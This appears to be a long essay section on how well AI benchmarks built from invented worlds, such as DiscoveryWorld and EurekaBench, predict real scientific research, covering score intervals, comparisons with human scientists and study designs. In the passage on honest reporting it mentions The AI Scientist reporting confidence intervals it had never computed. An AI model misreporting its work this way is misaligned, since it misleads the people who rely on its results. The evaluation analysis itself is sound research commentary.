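The subject gets 11 of the 24 laws right, or 46%. With so few worlds, the 95% interval for its true success rate is wide, from about 28% to 65%. The whole interval lies above 11.7%, the upper bound on how often it guesses correctly, estimated from the runs without experiments. A subject that guessed right 11.7% of the time would get 11 or more out of 24 only about once in 30,000 tests, so the experiments must have helped. If it typically needed about 30 readings, a leaked list of laws is unlikely to explain its success.

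The result is much less useful for ranking subjects. Another subject that solved 15 of the 24 worlds would have an interval from 43% to 79%, which overlaps widely with the first subject's. To estimate a success rate of about 46% to within ten points either way, the testers would need about 95 worlds.

Four attempts in each of the same 24 worlds would not be a substitute for testing in more worlds, because a subject tends to succeed repeatedly in some worlds and fail repeatedly in others. Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of its single attempts in DiscoverPhysics. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success in every world, five attempts per world would have produced at least one pass in 78% of the worlds, but the actual figure was 50%.

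## How far a result in an invented world applies to real science

If a subject finds 11 laws in 24 boxes, a laboratory thinking of using it would still want to know whether it could discover something new about enzymes or alloys. The main objection to invented worlds is that they leave out much of what scientists depend on, so a score could be too low or too high as a guide to research.

### What invented worlds leave out

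The score could be too low because real scientists succeed partly through what they know. In the enzyme search of September 2026, Claude's agent probably found a row of repeated DNA interesting because biologists already knew about CRISPR. A subject can't use that kind of recognition in an unrelated world. A subject that knows a great deal of biology but chooses experiments badly might fail in the box world and still be useful to biologists.

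The score could be too high because the designers have already narrowed down the possible causes. In the box, the subject knows that only two dials and a switch can affect the display. A chemist whose reaction works on Monday and fails on Tuesday has to consider the temperature, the humidity, the supplier of each ingredient and perhaps how the glassware was washed. Three inputs form three pairs that could interact, but 30 form 435. Critics of BACON objected that its programmers had chosen the columns of data for it, and the same objection applies to any world whose designers have chosen the variables for the subject.

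Several people who build or study such tests accept this. ARIA describes its five worlds as a test of how a system searches for hidden rules, "rather than end-to-end real-world discovery". *TruthInsightBench* (2026) criticizes two other simulated worlds, ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld, for leaving out real data and real standards of evidence.

A test that grades only the final law, such as a formula for the box, also can't show how honestly a subject reports its evidence. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) notes that the developers of The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers, found it reporting confidence intervals it had never computed.

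### One component of research

Defenders of invented worlds can reply that these tests deliberately measure one component of research. An eyesight test doesn't show that someone can drive, but it is useful because we know from other evidence that drivers need to see. There is little comparable evidence that real research depends on the component an invented world measures.

The importance of being able to work out laws from experiments depends on how this ability combines with the other things a project needs. Suppose a project succeeds only if the scientist has the relevant knowledge (90% likely), works out the new law from experiments (50%) and gets the equipment to work (40%). If these are independent, the project succeeds 18% of the time, and a perfect experimenter would double that to 36%. Suppose instead that the equipment always works and either knowledge or experiments alone can give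 the answer. Then the project succeeds 95% of the time, and a perfect experimenter would add only five percentage points. Scores from invented worlds should therefore be most useful in fields where existing knowledge rarely gives the answer.

Some evidence suggests that the component is at least separate from knowledge. *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (Allen Institute for AI, April 2026) reports that when the institute released ScienceWorld in 2022, models that earned an A on a multiple-choice school science exam failed more than 90% of ScienceWorld's tasks, although both covered the same material. In one task, the subject has to find the boiling point of an unknown substance with a thermometer and a stove. Some of the failures presumably came from unfamiliarity with text-based games, which makes the evidence weaker than it looks.

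The component may not predict success. In research on hiring, Paul Sackett and colleagues estimated in 2022 that work samples, in which applicants do part of the job, have a correlation of 0.33 with later job performance, compared with 0.40 for tests of job knowledge. These figures don't concern scientists in particular, or AI systems at all, but they are a reason not to assume that a test predicts performance better than an exam does because it looks more like the work.

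More direct evidence would come from improving the component and seeing whether research improves too. The EvoSCM harness, which organises the testing of hypotheses, greatly improved GPT-5.5's results in DiscoverPhysics. If it also helped GPT-5.5 with real research problems, that would be good evidence that the skill matters outside the test. Nobody appears to have tried this.

### Trained scientists as a control

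Testers can also check whether a world is fair by giving it to trained scientists. If an AI system solves 20% of a set of worlds, either the system is weak or the worlds are unfair, and testers can't tell which from the score alone. Unlike the automatic solver, a scientist has no list of possible laws, so one who succeeds shows that the world can be solved in the way its designers intended.

The best-known comparison of this kind uses DiscoveryWorld, which Jansen, Côté and colleagues (*DISCOVERYWORLD*, 2024) describe as the first virtual environment for complete cycles of discovery. The subject plays a scientist in a colony on "Planet X" who walks around a grid, picks things up, measures them with instruments and acts on the conclusions. The 120 tasks cover eight themes, such as dating ancient objects and finding the cause of an illness, each with three levels of difficulty and five random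 variants per level. In the reactor theme, the subject must discover which property of a crystal determines its resonance frequency. In one variant, the frequency is 96 times the density plus 102.

The human subjects were 11 scientists with a master's degree or doctorate, whom the team hired through a freelancing website. They did one variant of each normal and challenge task, with up to an hour for each. The AI subjects were three agents built on GPT-4o. The table compares the scientists' results at the hardest level with those of ReAct, the agent that completed the most tasks. "Explained" is the average score for stating the discovery behind the solution.

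| Challenge task | Scientists: completed | Scientists: explained | ReAct: completed | ReAct: explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the unusual species from its proteins | 100% | 100% | 40% | 60% |
| Mix a rust remover | 89% | 77% | 40% | 0% |
| Date ancient objects | 36% | 9% | 20% | 0% |
| Tune a reactor | 33% | 25% | 0% | 20% |
| Find what plants need to grow | 70% | 32% | 40% | 0% |
| Trace an illness | 11% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
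| Launch a rocket into orbit | 11% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Translate an unknown language | 100% | 68% | 0% | 0% |

Across both levels, the scientists completed 66% of the tasks and ReAct completed 18%. At least one scientist completed every task, so none was impossible. But for some tasks, completion is a poor measure of discovery. In the dating task, the subject has to mark the oldest of three unknown objects, so a guess is right a third of the time. The scientists did little better than chance, and almost none of them could explain how to date the objects. Some scientists also tuned the reactor by trying every frequency.

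Comparing the human scientists with the agents is less fair than comparing tasks. The scientists could carry experience from one task to the next, whereas the agents started afresh each time. They also used a graphical display that showed more of the surroundings. The agents had to stop after 1,000 steps, while the scientists averaged 3,458 on the hardest illness task. That limit probably mattered less than it seems to, because most of the scientists' steps were walking and the agents could teleport.

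A bigger difficulty is that the agents were bad at things that have little to do with science. Jansen and colleagues also gave them ten simple exercises. ReAct, one of the agents, succeeded in only one of five attempts at getting through a building with closed doors, and in one of five at finding a particular room in a house. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the agents were competent at many of the components of discovery but couldn't put them together. That may be right, but if an agent can't find its way to the laboratory, its failure shows little about its ability to form hypotheses. Testers who want to measure discovery should choose a world that is easy to move around in, or report scores only for subjects that have passed exercises like these.

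Testers could also check whether a world measures scientific skill at all by comparing how experienced researchers and equally intelligent people with no research training perform in it. If the researchers did no better, the world would probably be measuring something else, such as patience or skill at puzzles. Jansen and colleagues hired only scientists, so they couldn't make this comparison. Their 11 scientists received less than $4,000 in total, about what it cost to run one of the cheaper agents on all 120 tasks, so adding a second group need not be expensive.

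### DiscoveryWorld since 2024

In April 2026 Ai2 wrote that some of the best systems complete about 20% of the harder DiscoveryWorld tasks, while human scientists complete about 70%. The human figure is apparently the 66% from 2024, rounded up. The AI figure also seems to be old, because Peter Jansen, who led the work, describes in the same article what the best systems could do "a year ago". He doubts they have improved much since.

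The gap between AI systems and scientists may have closed. The best ScienceWorld scores rose from below 10% in 2022 to the low 80s by early 2025, and no DiscoveryWorld scores appear to exist for the strongest models of autumn 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

New scores would also require new variants of the tasks, because a model could have learned the answers to the official ones by now. The official tasks use random seeds zero to four, and anyone can download the program and read descriptions of the solutions. Other seeds would change the answers but not the 24 kinds of task.

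DiscoveryWorld tests whether a subject can use ordinary scientific knowledge to find a new particular fact. No subject can know beforehand which object on Planet X is oldest, but to work it out it must know that people made stone tools before bronze ones and that radioactive substances decay. The original paper describes the worlds as realistic "so that background knowledge can be sensibly applied", which is more accurate than Ai2's claim that the fictional settings stop agents from relying on prior knowledge. This makes the test closer to what most scientists do than a test in an altered or unrelated world, but it also makes it harder to separate a subject's ability to discover things from what it already knows.

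### Abilities that simulations leave out

Real research also requires abilities that none of these worlds test. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) discusses several. It is by Ross King, who led the development of Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them in a physical laboratory.

One of these abilities is inventing a new kind of experiment or measurement, rather than choosing the settings on an instrument that already exists. Many great advances depended on a new way of observing, such as the telescope or the DNA sequencer. To invent one, a scientist has to work out what observable difference a hypothesis would make if it were true, think of something that could reveal that difference, and find a way to build it from the materials available.

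Another is telling a failed theory from a failed experiment. When a prediction fails, the theory may be false, or the sample may be contaminated or the instrument faulty. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson picked up a faint hiss from every direction with their radio antenna. They checked the equipment and cleaned out pigeon droppings before they learned that the hiss was radiation left over from the early universe. In a simulation, a programmer would have had to put the hiss there. King writes that simulation cannot "reveal phenomena absent from the model".

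Even following a known procedure takes judgement. King quotes a yeast protocol that says to incubate the cells "with shaking overnight", which could mean 12 to 24 hours at 20 to 400 revolutions per minute. A simulated instrument instead requires an exact number and returns an error without one.

Designers could include some of this. King recommends that tests introduce instrument failures, contaminated samples and calibration that drifts over time. The display on the box might read slightly higher after every ten readings, so that only a subject that repeated an early reading would notice. To test whether a subject can invent a measurement, a designer could include a force too weak to move one particle visibly but detectable with a long row of particles. A subject that thought of building the row would have made its own instrument. But the designer would still have decided what a row of particles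 can do, so the subject could only invent instruments that the simulator allows.

This objection is weaker for present AI systems. According to King, existing AI systems in real laboratories also choose from a small set of actions that people have defined. Adam could choose among growth experiments on yeast but couldn't decide to build a microscope. A world with fixed instruments is a reasonable model of such systems, but a much poorer model of a scientist who is free to change the laboratory.

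### Real problems in simulators

A test can also take its questions from real research but run the experiments in a simulator. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this with 26 problems that scientists have only partly solved, including how Antarctic ice shelves deform and why models of a fusion reactor disagree about its power. The subject works for up to four hours with simulators, most of which researchers in the field already use, and submits an explanation and a program that makes predictions.

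Experts wrote 306 questions about what a good explanation should account for, and two AI judges decided how many each submission could answer. The maximum score on both measures below is 100%.

| Subject | Accuracy of predictions | Insight questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.9% | 25.9% |
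| Human scientists' published work | 48.8% | 69.7% |

Astra predicted nearly as well as the scientists but explained much less. Similarly, in SciGame it predicted well but rarely found the exact formula. Geng and colleagues also report that the agents failed to run experiments that would reduce their uncertainty, which resembles the most common reason Claude Opus 4.7 failed in DiscoverPhysics. Finding the same weakness in invented worlds and in real problems is some evidence that the invented worlds measure something relevant, but the evidence is weak because the tests used different harnesses and nobody planned them as a comparison.

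The human score comes from published research, which probably took months or years. The experts also drew some of the insight questions from that research, which favored the scientists who did it. Their 27-point lead over Fable 5.1 therefore probably overstates their advantage.

Prior knowledge is also harder to control here than in an invented world. Geng and colleagues blocked web access to the papers behind each problem, but they acknowledge that a model may have been trained on them. The risk of prior exposure is greater in *ResearchGym*. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five published machine-learning papers, withheld the method each proposed, and asked agents to do better than earlier methods. The tasks are real research, but the withheld methods are in print, so a newer model may reproduce one from its training data and appear to have invented it.

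### When nature or events hold the answer

Testers can avoid questions whose answers are already in print by asking about unpublished results. The oldest large test of this kind is CASP, a competition held every two years since 1994 to predict the shapes of proteins. Laboratories that have measured a new structure hold it back until the competitors have submitted their predictions. Success in CASP applies directly to real science because the task is to predict real structures. AlphaFold 2 won in 2020, and biologists now have its predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

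But an unpublished result can still be predictable from published ones. In 2024 Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the effects measured in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the real effects at 0.85, and at 0.90 for experiments that were still unpublished. The model could not have memorised the unpublished results, but its training text contained enough about people for it to guess them. Predicting results this way is useful, but it is not discovery by experiment. SciGame's laws from recent papers have the same weakness, since Astra could predict some of them without any observations.

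*Adversarial Fast-Moving Real-World Domains as Test Beds For Benchmarking AI Scientist Capabilities*, a proposal at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes its answers from Formula One rather than from science. Formula One teams redesign their cars for each season and keep the designs secret until they show them. Models proposed ideas for the 2026 cars, and the testers compared these with 40 innovations that the teams then revealed. The best model, GPT-5.2, proposed 166 ideas and matched ten of the innovations. If each match came from a single idea, about 6% of its ideas matched an innovation.

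The other test in the proposal uses Magic: The Gathering, a card game whose publisher regularly releases new cards. Models built 108 decks from a newly changed set of cards, and the testers compared them with 19 decks from a professional tournament. The more often models chose a card, the more widely professionals tended to use it, with a correlation of 0.74. But even the models' best deck contained only five of the seven new cards in the professional deck it most resembled, which finished third in the tournament.

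These contests have real experts, real stakes and answers that the testers do not know when they write the questions. New cards and new seasons also provide fresh material. However, the tests leave out experiments, because the models only propose ideas and never try them on a track or in a game. A good idea that no team used counts as a miss. A great deal of prior knowledge is also relevant, because the rules for the 2026 cars had been public since 2024 and engineers and journalists had plenty of time to discuss them.

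| Test | Source of the answer | Experiments | Main route for prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box with two dials | A program | Yes | General habits, such as trying simple formulas |
| Partly solved research problems | Experts and published work | Yes, in simulators | The papers behind each problem |
| Published papers with the method withheld | The papers | Yes, by running code | The withheld method itself |
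| Protein structures in CASP | Laboratory measurements | No | Known structures of similar proteins |
| Formula One designs | Racing teams | No | Earlier cars and published rules |

None of the realistic tests in the table combines experiments with strict control of prior knowledge. A laboratory could come closer to doing both by having subjects investigate a newly made material or organism with real instruments. That would be slow and expensive, and subjects who knew about similar materials or organisms would still have an advantage.

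### A study of whether scores transfer

The simplest way to find out whether success in invented worlds predicts success in research would be to measure both in the same subjects, but no published study appears to have done so. Oblinger expects results from Alien Biology to extend to other domains, but he has no scores yet to support this. Success doesn't always carry over even from one invented world to another. In ARIA's test, GPT-5.5 did much better than Gemini 3.5 Flash in the chemistry world but slightly worse in the world of causal relationships.

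A study would need at least three measurements for each subject: its score in sealed, unrelated worlds, its score on an exam about the relevant field, and its results on real research problems. The exam matters because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose that scores in invented worlds have a correlation of 0.8 with research results, and that each has a correlation of 0.9 with exam scores. The correlation that remains after allowing for the exam is

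(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.9) / (1 − 0.9²) = −0.05.

The impressive 0.8 would then come entirely from what the exam already measures, and a laboratory could save itself the trouble of building worlds.

The research problems should be open questions that an experiment can settle within a few weeks. King recommends fixing the question, the system and the permitted human help before anyone knows the result, then having independent people check the claim. Each subject would need to attempt many problems, because luck strongly affects any single project. If the research results have a reliability of 0.5 and the scores from invented worlds have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. The study would need nearly 30 subjects to distinguish that from zero with 95% confidence.

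There aren't thirty unrelated AI systems, since many share a developer or a base model. A more practical study would hold knowledge constant by running one model in several harnesses, or by comparing versions of a model that differ only in how their developers trained them to experiment. The researchers would rank these systems by their performance in invented worlds, publish the ranking, and then give them all the same research problems. If the higher-ranked systems also made more discoveries that independent laboratories could confirm, differences in knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.
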